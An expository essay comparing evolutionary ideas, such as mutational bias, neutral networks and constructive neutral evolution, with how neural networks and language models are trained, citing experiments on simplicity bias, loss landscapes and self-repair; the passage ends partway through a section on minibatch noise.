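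A common RNA shape can become fixed in a population instead of a rare one, even if the rare one is fitter. Schaper and Louis simulated 1,000 individuals whose 12-letter RNA could change into either of two better shapes. The common shape had φ = 0.067 and a fitness advantage of 0.002. The rare one had φ = 0.0015, and they varied its advantage. No single mutation led from one to the other. The common shape was much more likely to reach fixation, even when the rare one was much fitter. By a rough calculation with one mutation at a time, the rare shape would need about 50 times the advantage to be as likely to reach fixation as the common one. The common shape does even better than this calculation predicts when all individuals have the same sequence, because the same mutant then arises repeatedly in quick succession.

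Schaper and Louis call this effect the arrival of the frequent. Like genetic drift, it can leave a population with something other than the best option. But drift doesn't favor any neutral variant over another, whereas here the common shape wins because mutation produces it more often. If mutation produced both shapes equally often, the fitter one would usually win, with population size and drift unchanged. If drift alone decided the outcome, repeated runs should scatter evenly over equally good options, but with unequal supply most runs should end at the common one.

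This effect also differs from the long-run balance that Sella and Hirsh described, in which a population visits every genotype many times and so eventually spends more time at the fitter ones. A shape that would take 10¹³ generations to appear can't benefit from its fitness in this way, because the environment will have changed long before then.

Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, tested the idea on natural RNA. They took sequences of six lengths from a public database, predicted their shapes and grouped similar ones together, then did the same with random sequences, which natural selection had not acted on. At length 126, about 10¹² of these coarse shapes are possible, but the natural sequences had only 68. One million random sequences were enough to produce all 68. Over all six lengths, random sampling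 found 224 of the 225 natural shapes and predicted fairly well how often each one occurs in nature (correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 on a logarithmic scale).

These results don't show that selection played no part. An RNA molecule's function depends on its shape, and Dingle and colleagues suggest that evolution keeps the first shape that is good enough and then improves the details of the sequence. The method also has weaknesses. The same software predicted the shapes for both sets of sequences, so its errors could make the sets look more alike, although a second database with shapes determined by another method gave similar results. Databases also contain more of the molecules that interest biologists. The shape of transfer RNA, a molecule that helps build proteins, is much more common in the database than random sampling predicts.

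### From weights to functions

Dingle and colleagues draw a parallel with neural networks. Many weight settings give the same function, meaning the same output for every input, just as many sequences give the same shape. Because weights vary continuously, the counterpart to the number of sequences is a volume of weight settings, or more precisely the probability that randomly drawn weights give the function.

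A single threshold unit with two weights, w₁ and w₂, is simple enough that each function's share of the weight settings can be calculated exactly. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. If the only inputs are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the outputs depend on the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. If both weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, every direction in the plane of weights is equally likely, so a function's share is the angle it covers divided by 360 degrees.

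| Outputs for (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Weights | Share of all settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | both positive | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 0 | both negative | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 1/8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 1 | w₁ negative, w₂ positive, w₂ larger in size | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 0 | w₁ negative, w₂ positive, w₁ larger in size | 1/8 |

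Now suppose the training data contain one example, with input (1,0) and target output 1. Three functions fit it perfectly. Among the weight settings that fit, half give 1, 1, 1; a quarter give 1, 0, 1; and a quarter give 1, 0, 0. All three functions have the same training loss, but a random search would find 1, 1, 1 twice as often as either of the others.

The two functions with the largest shares are also the simplest, because they ignore the input. Louis (2025) mentions a general proof of this tendency in the lecture slides *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*. For a threshold unit of this kind, every number of 1s among the outputs is equally likely, so in the example zero, one, two and three 1s each have a probability of a quarter. The constant function that outputs all 1s gets a whole quarter, while the two functions that output a single 1 divide a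 quarter between them.

Larger networks have a far stronger bias. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one came from about 1 per cent of weight settings.

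If the same curve holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples can reveal only the first ten, and the rest is extrapolation. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that every common function has a short description, as measured by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses. In theory, we should expect this because an upper limit on a function's probability falls exponentially as its shortest description gets longer, though this does not prove that a given network is biased.

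### Does training follow the shares?

These counts concern random weights, but training does not draw weights at random until some of them fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that training samples the well-fitting settings roughly evenly. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training up to a million networks on the same task.

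In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They trained it on 10,000 images until it got all of them right, then had it label 100 new ones. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same 100 labels, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. For comparison, they needed random weights that fit all 10,000 images. Such weights are far too rare to find by direct sampling, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes very wide networks with random weights.

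The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of functions, out of 10³⁰, made up 90 per cent of the results in each, and their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7 per cent of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues got similar results with other training methods, several other kinds of network, and data consisting of film reviews and images of clothing, although the fit was looser in some cases.

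Agreement between two sets of probabilities doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues later changed the shares and checked whether the trained networks changed too (*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, 2023). They again used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, but with a ten-layer network. Its neurons used the tanh function, for which the bias towards simple functions weakens as the random weights get larger. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, with 1,000 random starts for each target function.

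With small starting weights, the networks usually learned a function simpler than the target. With weights eight times as large, they usually learned one more complex than the target, and they made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs when the target was simple. Even these networks were strongly biased toward simple functions, and the simplest were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as an average one. But complex functions are so much more numerous that the networks usually learned one of them anyway. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), concludes that the usual bias exactly counteracts the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

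This is better evidence for a causal role than the correlation is, but using larger random weights changed both the shares and the starting point of training. A network with large starting weights might keep more of its initial, complicated function because training changes it relatively little, and the results do not distinguish this explanation from an effect of the shares.

The training method also affects which solution is found. In the threshold unit, the example (1,0) multiplies w₂ by zero, so training changes only w₁. Suppose training on a smooth loss increases w₁ in tiny steps. If training stops as soon as the unit gets the example right, a w₁ that started negative ends up just above zero, too small to outweigh a negative w₂. If training continues indefinitely, w₁ keeps growing and eventually outweighs any negative w₂.

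| Outputs for (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Random weights that fit | Training stops at first fit | Training continues indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

The function 1, 1, 1 keeps its share of one half throughout. But the two functions that random sampling finds equally often can differ in frequency by a factor of three after training, or one of them can disappear. Agreement within a factor of ten, as in the experiment with digits, is consistent with a threefold difference.

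Mingard and colleagues describe the random-weight shares as a first approximation. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, shifted the probabilities slightly but measurably. Changing the batch size did too, although a different learning rate could compensate for that. They also compared their trained networks with the neural tangent kernel, a model of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. The functions it found covered only about 66 per cent of the trained networks, a surprisingly poor match for a model of training. They suspected that the infinitely small steps were the cause.

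Counting weight settings does little to explain which frequencies the clock-face networks of Nanda and colleagues use. Two networks that add correctly with different frequencies compute the same function, so a count by function cannot distinguish them. One could count weight settings by frequency instead. But if the starting weights are drawn the same way for every number on the clock, the relabelling that turns one frequency into another leaves the distribution of weights unchanged. Every frequency then has the same share, so the theory predicts that all are equally likely. The count could still help to explain why networks keep three to five frequencies rather than one or twenty, because relabelling never changes the number of frequencies.

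Training does not always end with the solution it finds first. The main network memorised its training sums long before it switched to computing them with waves. Mingard and colleagues mostly stopped training at the first perfect fit, so they would have recorded the memorising network.

### A lone walker and a large population

Once a search has found a solution, it may keep moving among equally good versions of it. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen found that where an evolving population spends its time on its genotype network depends on the population's size, even though all the genotypes on the network are equally fit.

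In a network of three genotypes in a row, A–B–C, where every other mutation is fatal, A and C each have one neutral neighbour and B has two. If the population is small and mutations are rare, its members almost always share one genotype, and the population moves through the network in a random walk. At each step a random mutation occurs, and the population stays where it is if the mutation is fatal. A step from A to B is then as likely as a step from B to A, so in the long run the population spends a third of its time at each genotype. Its average number of neutral neighbours over time is (1 + 2 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.33.

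A large population with many mutations occupies all three genotypes at once. Individuals at A and C lose more of their offspring to fatal mutations than individuals at B do, so B becomes more common. Let x be the share of the population at A, and also at C, and let y be the share at B. Mutants arrive at A only from B, in proportion to y, while they arrive at B from both ends, in proportion to 2x. The shares are stable when these arrivals stand in the same ratio as the shares themselves:

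y/x = 2x/y

This gives y = √2 x. About 41% of the population is at B and 29% is at each end, so the average number of neutral neighbours is √2, or about 1.41. The population has become more robust to mutation, although robustness doesn't benefit any individual during its own life.

The difference can be much larger on a real genotype network. Van Nimwegen and colleagues examined a network of 51,028 RNA sequences, each 18 letters long and all with the same shape. The sequences have between 1 and 24 neutral neighbours, with an average of 12.0. The theory predicts an average of 15.7 for a large population. Simulated populations reached that average when population size times mutation rate was above 500, and stayed near 12 when it was below 1.

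In a large population, a genotype does well if it has many neighbours, those neighbours also have many neighbours, and so on across the network. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) therefore warns against describing the effect as a simple tendency towards highly connected parts. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* (Smerlak, 2021) applies the theory to Maynard Smith's word game and finds that some sequences of steps become less likely as the population grows.

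Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, confirmed the main prediction in the laboratory. They let an enzyme evolve in bacteria and counted a mutant as working if it had at least 75 per cent of the original activity. In 22 lineages they tested one mutant per generation and went back to the previous sequence if it failed. In one large population they tested 435 mutants per generation and kept all that worked. At the start, 48 per cent of random mutants worked. By the end, 39 per cent worked in the single lineages and 50 per cent in the large population. There was only one large population, but its percentage hardly fluctuated between generations.

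A training run adjusts a single network, so the lone walker seems the natural comparison. It fits the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues well, because that procedure visits settings of equal loss equally often. A network trained this way would not spend extra time at settings where further changes are harmless.

But a single walker can also spend more time at robust genotypes if it always moves to one of its neutral neighbours. On the three genotypes in a row, it then spends half its time at B and a quarter at each end, so the average number of neutral neighbours is 1.5, even higher than in a large population. The algorithm of Kucharavy and colleagues, which keeps the best of 20 altered copies, would behave similarly on a flat stretch, because at least one copy would usually keep the loss low.

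Ordinary training with minibatches follows neither rule. It takes each step without first checking whether the loss will rise, and if it does, later gradients push the weights back. A large population becomes robust because its robust members outbreed the others, which cannot happen with a single network. Minibatch noise can still move a network towards flat regions, but by a different mechanism that depends on the form of the noise.

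### Paths between trained networks

A walker that moves only between weights of equal loss stays in the connected region where it starts. The weights that give a neural network the same loss could form one connected region, like a single genotype network, or many separate ones, like the 64 groups of RNA sequences. The usual test is to train two networks from different random starts and look for a path between their weights along which the loss stays low.

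The loss normally rises steeply in the middle of a straight line between two trained networks. But in 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. each found curved paths between image-recognition networks along which the loss hardly rose. Garipov et al. needed only two straight segments joined together. Solutions that had seemed to lie in separate valleys were in the same one.

The loss barrier on the straight line between two trained networks comes partly from the order of their neurons. Suppose that two networks differ only in that their neurons for vertical and horizontal strokes have swapped places. Halfway between the networks, both neurons are a mixture of the two detectors, and the network can no longer tell the strokes apart. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reordered the neurons of one network to match those of another before drawing the line. This nearly eliminated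 the barrier for sufficiently wide image-recognition networks. Much of the apparent distance between two trained networks can therefore come from the order of their neurons.

More recent work shows that the training method affects how easily such paths can be found. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four kinds of small network on handwritten digits. They used two methods, SGD with batches of 64 images and a quasi-Newton method that uses all the images at every step and estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For each kind of network and each method, they trained from 75 random starts and kept the 48 networks with the lowest training loss. They then searched for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs in each set. Each path was a straight line plus ten adjustable waves, and they recorded the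 highest loss along it.

In three of the four kinds of network, the paths between SGD solutions had lower barriers than the paths between quasi-Newton solutions. The exception was the autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. The quasi-Newton networks also had larger weights, lay further apart and reached a much lower training loss. The lower loss does not seem to explain the pattern, which persisted when Yu and Morozov compared versions saved at the point where each network did best on new images. At that point the two methods performed about equally well.

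The barriers are upper limits, because a more flexible path might have gone lower. Yu and Morozov also did not reorder the neurons, so part of each barrier may come from how the neurons are labelled. The two methods differ in both minibatch noise and the use of curvature, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of these matters.

These results are compatible with the finding of Mingard and colleagues that the choice of optimiser is secondary, because Mingard and colleagues compared what the networks do and Yu and Morozov compared where their weights are. Two optimisers could favour the same functions but build them from weights in quite different regions. The close match between training and random sampling is therefore little evidence about loss-neutral features of the weights, such as the frequencies of an adding network.

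## Constructive neutral evolution: complexity that brings no benefit

Genetic drift can decide which of several equally good variants a population ends up with, and unequal supply can decide which one it finds first, but neither explains why some organisms need elaborate machinery for a job that their relatives do without it. The standard example comes from trypanosomes, the single-celled parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Their mitochondria, which help supply the cell's energy, copy genes into RNA messages, most of which are unusable until they are edited. McDermott, Lukeš and colleagues (2026), in *Stunning Intricacies of RNA Editing Complexes RECC, RESC, and REH2C*, report that 12 of the 18 messages need editing. The resulting proteins are quite ordinary, but making them takes three large protein complexes, which insert or delete the letter U at exact places, and hundreds of kinds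 of small guide RNA, which specify those places.

In 1993 Patrick Covello and Michael Gray proposed that the ability to edit came before the genetic damage it repairs, and made that damage harmless. The more obvious explanation, that editing evolved to repair damaged genes, requires the damage to have come first, but selection should have removed cells with so many broken genes long before a repair system could evolve. Arlin Stoltzfus turned Covello and Gray's proposal into a general theory in 1999 and named it constructive neutral evolution. Gray and colleagues described its products in 2010 as "irremediable complexity".

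Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, explains the theory with a simpler kind of editing, which changes the RNA letter C to U. Suppose a protein comes out right only if its message has a U at a certain position. The theory then has four steps:

1. Spare capacity. An enzyme with some other job happens to change C to U at that position. The message already has a U there, so the enzyme makes no difference.
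2. Masking. A mutation in the gene puts a C in the message. Without the enzyme this would spoil the protein, and selection would remove the mutation. With the enzyme, the protein still comes out right.
3. Neutral spread. Since the mutation now does no harm, genetic drift can carry it to fixation.
4. Dependence. Every member of the population now needs the enzyme, and selection removes any mutation that disables it.

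The cell has gained an essential part but makes the same proteins as before. Selection contributes only by preserving what already works. In *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) add that the steps need not be exactly neutral, because slightly harmful changes can also spread, as in Ohta's theory.

### Why the steps are hard to reverse

A mutation that restores the original letter frees the position from its need for editing. Dependence accumulates anyway if there are many positions. Suppose that twenty positions could come to need editing, that each changes independently, and that mutations creating the need are ten times as common as mutations removing it. Over a long time each position must switch equally often in both directions, so

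10 × (share of time free) = 1 × (share of time dependent)

Each position therefore depends on the enzyme 10/11 of the time. A cell can lose the enzyme without harm only when none of the twenty positions depends on it, which has a probability of (1/11)²⁰.

| Mutations that create a dependency for each one that removes it | Share of time a position is dependent | Chance that all 20 are free |
|---|---|---|
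| 10 | 91% | 1 in 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 9% | 15% |

The ratio of ten is only an illustration, since Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe the theory as still largely verbal. The number of positions matters at least as much as the ratio. Even if removing a dependency were ten times as easy as creating one, at least one of the twenty positions would be dependent 85 per cent of the time.

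The positions may not be independent, either. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* points out that a new dependency can mask further mutations. For example, once an editing system is essential, more changes that require editing can become fixed.

Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, makes the same argument by counting arrangements. Ciliates, another group of single-celled organisms, store some genes in scrambled pieces in one nucleus and assemble working copies in another. A gene in six pieces has 23,040 possible arrangements, counting pieces that face backwards, and only one of them is unscrambled. Once the cell can reassemble its genes, nearly every path leads to more scrambling. This tendency therefore does not depend on drift. Stoltzfus compares it to power cords under a desk, which get tangled whether people move their devices for good reasons or for none.

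It is also only a tendency, since a single mutation that copied the assembled gene back into the storage nucleus would unscramble it in one step. The calculation with twenty positions leaves out such events because it assumes that dependencies disappear one at a time.

The spare part must also survive until something depends on it. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* reports an experiment in which *E. coli* bacteria carried either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. The bacteria with two copies tolerated more mutations, as the theory requires, but harmful mutations soon inactivated one of the copies, leaving the cell dependent on a single gene again. Redundancy can either disappear or turn into dependence, and the relative rates of the two processes determine which happens first.

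### Reconstructing ancient proteins

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from comparisons between species. For instance, the ribosome that builds the few proteins made in yeast mitochondria has 73 parts, while the trypanosome version has 126 and does the same kind of work. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues consider such cases suggestive but indirect. They prefer experiments that rebuild an ancestral protein and test what it could do.

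Gregory Finnigan and colleagues did this in 2012 for a pump that moves protons across membranes in yeast. The pump includes a ring that most organisms with a cell nucleus build from two kinds of protein. Fungi use three, because one of the genes duplicated. A reconstruction of the original protein could replace both its descendants in modern yeast. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* describes how the two copies became indispensable. Each lost a surface for binding to a neighbouring protein, while the other kept it. One mutation in each copy is enough to reproduce the losses.

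The pump experiment is good evidence for spare capacity, masking and dependence, and no one could find a new function that the third protein brought. The claim that the mutations spread by drift is an inference. Yeast populations are large, so selection could have favoured an advantage far too small for a laboratory growth test to detect. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* also reports at least eight independent duplications that resemble this one. We would expect such repetition if these changes happen easily by chance, but selection for some unknown benefit could also produce it.

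Georg Hochberg and colleagues provided evidence for the ratchet in *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes* (2020). Hydrophobic (water-repelling) patches on a protein's surface make it unstable and liable to clump. When two proteins bind, the surfaces between them are hidden from water, and mutations that make those surfaces more hydrophobic become harmless. Such mutations are also common, so they accumulate until neither protein is stable alone. In the ancient steroid hormone receptors that the team reconstructed, pairing contributed nothing detectable to function, yet exposing the surface between the paired proteins caused clumping. Most of the hundreds of families of protein complexes in their database showed signs of the same process. The result is useful because it identifies a mutational bias that drives the ratchet, whereas other accounts often assume one.

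Constructive neutral evolution does not fully explain every protein complex. Haemoglobin, for example, consists of four protein units. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues note that pairing may have begun neutrally, but that the step from two units to four immediately improved how the protein handles oxygen.

### The dispute over RNA editing

The biochemist Dave Speijer argued in 2006 that editing in trypanosomes does have a benefit. In the bloodstream, the parasites live on sugar and hardly use many of the mitochondrial genes that they need again inside an insect. A cell can lose an unused gene without immediate harm. Editing scatters the information for each protein over many pieces of DNA, some of which also serve genes in constant use, so a deletion is more likely to harm the cell at once. Selection would then favour parasites whose genes are scattered.

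A benefit of this kind could explain why editing persists, but it requires a genome that is already scattered, so it is a weaker explanation of how editing began. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues accept a mixed history, in which the machinery arose neutrally and selection later refined it. However, *Multiple G-quartet structures in pre-edited mRNAs suggest evolutionary driving force for RNA editing in trypanosomes* (2016) describes four-stranded folds in the unedited messages and concludes that they fit positive selection better than neutral evolution.

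*Hydrophobicity-Driven Increases in Editing in Mitochondrial mRNAs during the Evolution of Kinetoplastids* (2023) raises a different difficulty. Extensive editing is ancestral in the group that includes trypanosomes, but several lineages and genes later lost it, so the ratchet can reverse. The machinery also uses a lot of energy, and the group's close relatives have no traces of this kind of editing, which might have shown how it began.

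How much harm a spare editor does may depend on how many other messages it can alter. *Can transcriptome size and off-target effects explain the contrasting evolution of mitochondrial vs nuclear RNA editing?* (2025) proposes that such repair by editing is rare in the nucleus because an imprecise editor would alter too many other messages there. Mitochondria produce far fewer messages, so an editor that arose there by accident could be nearly harmless. The 2026 review by McDermott and colleagues, who include both Speijer and Julius Lukeš, a supporter of constructive neutral evolution, counts these editing systems as examples of it. The review keeps part of Speijer's account by suggesting that population bottlenecks and periods of mitochondrial inactivity set off the process.

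### Spare parts in language models

Experiments that remove parts of a language model show the closest thing neural networks have to spare capacity. A language model scores every possible next word. Its attention layers, each made up of several attention heads, move information between words, and other layers of neurons process the result. Each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can use.

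McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts and measured the score of the word that the intact model preferred. When they did this at middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss in score. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and layers of neurons that had been lowering the score lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the missing contribution accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the compensation.

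Earlier researchers had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that favors them by switching off random parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout. They wrote that protection against damage that never occurs in use looks like "a waste of parameters". They conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of the network and that backups help it recover. That explanation would be adaptationist, with backups being useful during training instead of afterwards.

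These experiments show that networks have spare capacity and can partly mask damage. They do not show that such damage spreads neutrally, because the researchers caused it themselves, or that networks depend on their backups, because the intact network works without them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Three main heads are responsible for much of the model's ability to pick the right name to complete a sentence, and earlier work had identified eight backups. When heads were removed one at a time from the intact model, a backup ranked as more important than a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Once the main heads were removed, the figure was 94 per cent. Constructive neutral evolution would predict that some main heads decay during training until the backups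 become essential. This comparison cannot test that prediction because it was made within one finished model.

Masking also needs to be nearly complete for a defect to spread neutrally. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models on ordinary text and found that the repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head. If compensation restores only 70 per cent of a lost contribution, the missing 30 per cent can still raise the loss, and training would tend to correct the defect.

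Some of the repair occurs without backup components. Before calculating its scores, a model rescales the running total to a standard size, so removing one contribution makes the others larger. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this might account for about 30 per cent of the repair, though they considered the figure rough. They also traced some of the effect to neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier contribution. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3, as if a backup had supplied the other 0.7.

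Newer work suggests that such cancelling is common. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers reduced this signal in steps to zero and then reversed it. The responses of later units followed nearly straight lines, which also predicted the responses at signal strengths not used to fit them. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should instead respond suddenly at some point. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these worked against the signal.

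Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition already exists in the intact model and that removing the signal only releases it. They studied a single task and chose units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of opposing units may not hold elsewhere. Their result still weakens the case for spare capacity, since many apparent backups are already active.

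### Parts that need each other

Parts that cancel each other may be better candidates for constructive neutral evolution than backup parts. A head that adds 1 and a neuron that subtracts 0.7 have the same effect on the score as a single head that adds 0.3. If the neuron came first, it could have offset an oversized contribution from the head, and the network would now depend on both.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found widespread cancelling between neighbouring layers in five of seven families of language models. They measured how closely the directions of two layers' outputs match, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for the same direction. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. The OLMo 7B model had no consistent cancelling at the 5 per cent point in training.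 Cancelling had appeared in its middle layers by 21 per cent, then spread and grew stronger despite weight decay.

This dependence builds up over time, as the theory predicts, but the loss was also falling, so the cancelling may have helped, and Patrawala and colleagues think it did. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. Corrections were also most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context. They suggest that a layer adds tentative information and the next layer removes what does not fit. Their measurements do not show that an unneeded correction existed first, or that it masked a defect which then spread neutrally.

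In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues directly tested whether layers depend on each other. They trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 500 categories. They then kept some of the lower layers fixed, replaced the weights in the layers above with random ones, and retrained those layers on the same photographs. With one or two layers fixed, the network regained its original accuracy of 62.5 per cent. With three to six fixed, it did worse, especially with four or five. The drop disappeared when they retrained the lower layers too.

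The original upper layers had worked well with these same lower layers, so a good solution existed, but training the upper layers alone did not find it. Yosinski and colleagues call such features fragile and co-adapted. The experiment shows that the layers depend on each other, but it does not show any of the three steps that should come before that dependence. The layers had learned together from the start, and none of them was ever spare. The recovery also suggests that gradient training can undo such a dependency when it can change both the upper and lower layers at once.

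### What a ratchet in training would need

For example, suppose two parts of a network respond identically to every input and contribute p and q to its output, and the task requires p + q = 1. Every setting on the line p + q = 1 then has the same loss, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). At (1, 0), the network can lose its second part without harm. At (0.5, 0.5) it needs both parts, and at (3, −2) the second part cancels most of what the first contributes. The network can do without one of the parts only at settings very close to (1, 0) or (0, 1).

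There can be far more ways for parts to depend on each other than to work independently. *Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den* (Walsh, 2026) makes a similar point about an artificial-life model in which interlocking complexity grows even though it isn't needed. If parts can be added without effect, solutions with one more part outnumber the simpler ones, because they include every simpler solution with a useless part added.

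Random mutation, as in the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, would move the network along the line from (1, 0) and make the spare part indispensable without changing the loss. Gradient training would not move the network along this line. The output depends only on p + q, so the loss has the same slope in p and q on every example. Each step changes both by the same amount, and without weight decay p − q keeps its starting value. Minibatch noise also moves p and q together, so it does not change p − q either.

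A network that starts with both contributions near zero therefore goes straight to about (0.5, 0.5). It comes to depend on both parts by lowering the loss, and neither part was ever spare. Real parts rarely respond identically, so their slopes can differ and some wandering is possible. But the example shows that interdependent parts in a trained network are not, by themselves, evidence of constructive neutral evolution.

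It is also unclear whether dependencies in a network would be hard to reverse. A gradient step changes all the weights at once and could undo many dependencies together, like the mutation that unscrambles a whole ciliate gene. On the equal-loss set, however, the gradient does not push the weights toward independence. Dependencies could then persist simply because so many settings have them, provided that something moves the weights among those settings.

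The remaining requirement is that useless parts carry little or no penalty. Frank distinguishes neutral decay from decay that saves resources. For example, computer engineers began storing data redundantly across several hard drives, so they could buy cheaper, less reliable drives. The drives got worse because quality was expensive, not by chance. Genetic drift can outweigh a small penalty, but weight decay applies its penalty at every training step, so even a small effect can accumulate steadily.

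To test for a ratchet directly, researchers could train a network until its loss levelled off on both the training data and new data, then continue training without weight decay. At regular intervals they would remove each part in turn, put it back, and count how many removals raised the loss by more than a fixed amount. Constructive neutral evolution predicts that this number should rise while the loss of the intact network stays constant. Runs with different amounts of minibatch noise, including none, would show whether noise drives the rise. Removing parts in pairs would help distinguish a part that does nothing from one with a backup.

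To test the order of events, researchers could add a part that contributes nothing at first and measure how often the network comes to depend on it. They could also start from networks in which two parts share a job and measure how often one of them becomes dispensable. The ratio of these two rates would replace the invented ratio of ten to one in the calculation above.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Nanda and colleagues' adding network came to depend more on its five frequencies while its training loss was flat, but they attribute this to weight decay. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one missing attention head grew roughly in proportion to the amount of further training on a task. That experiment did not hold the loss constant. It also measured how well the model performed without the head, whereas the ratchet predicts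 that the model will come to need more of its parts.

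## Noise that pushes training in a set direction

A ratchet needs something that moves the weights among settings of equal loss, and minibatch noise is the obvious candidate. Theory and experiments on small networks often suggest that this noise causes directed motion, which has a preferred direction on average. Separate runs then move toward the same settings, and neither a benefit nor chance explains the networks' features. If the noise instead caused random motion, called wandering, training would end at an arbitrary point of the equal-loss set, much as genetic drift leaves a population with an arbitrary neutral variant.

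*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example, a network that has to return its input unchanged. In the one-number version, the first layer multiplies the input x by w₁ and the second multiplies the result by w₂, so the network returns x whenever w₁w₂ = 1. The weight settings that satisfy this, such as (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1), form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The training target is x plus a random error ε, which the network can't predict. If x and ε are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is 1 everywhere on the curve.

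Arditi and colleagues trained this network from four starting points, with one example per step and a learning rate of 0.01. Each run quickly reached the curve, then moved slowly along it and settled near (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The loss does not push the weights away from (2, ½), so something else must have moved them.

### Why the noise does not push along a symmetry

Let r be the target minus the network's output on one example. The loss on that example is r², and its derivatives are −2rxw₂ with respect to w₁ and −2rxw₁ with respect to w₂. At (2, ½), the gradient is therefore a multiple of (½, 2) for every example. The curve runs in the direction (2, −½) at that point, which is perpendicular to the gradient because ½ × 2 − 2 × ½ = 0.

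The same is true of any continuous symmetry that leaves the loss on every example unchanged. If the loss on an example is constant along some direction, its gradient has no component in that direction. A minibatch gradient is an average of such gradients, and minibatch noise is the difference between two such averages, so neither has a component along the symmetry. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write this as ∇ℓ · J = 0, where ℓ is the loss on one example and J is the direction in which the symmetry moves the weights.

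The random sampling of gene copies does not depend on what a variant does, so genetic drift acts at full strength on neutral variants. Minibatch noise, by contrast, affects the weights only through the loss, so it has no component, at least to first order, in directions that leave every example's loss unchanged.

### Why the weights move anyway

If training took infinitely small steps, a limit called gradient flow, the weights would never slide along the curve. The quantity

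C = w₁² − w₂²

would keep its starting value, because its rate of change is proportional to the component of the gradient along the symmetry. C measures how unbalanced the two weights are. It equals 3.75 at (2, ½) and 0 at (1, 1).

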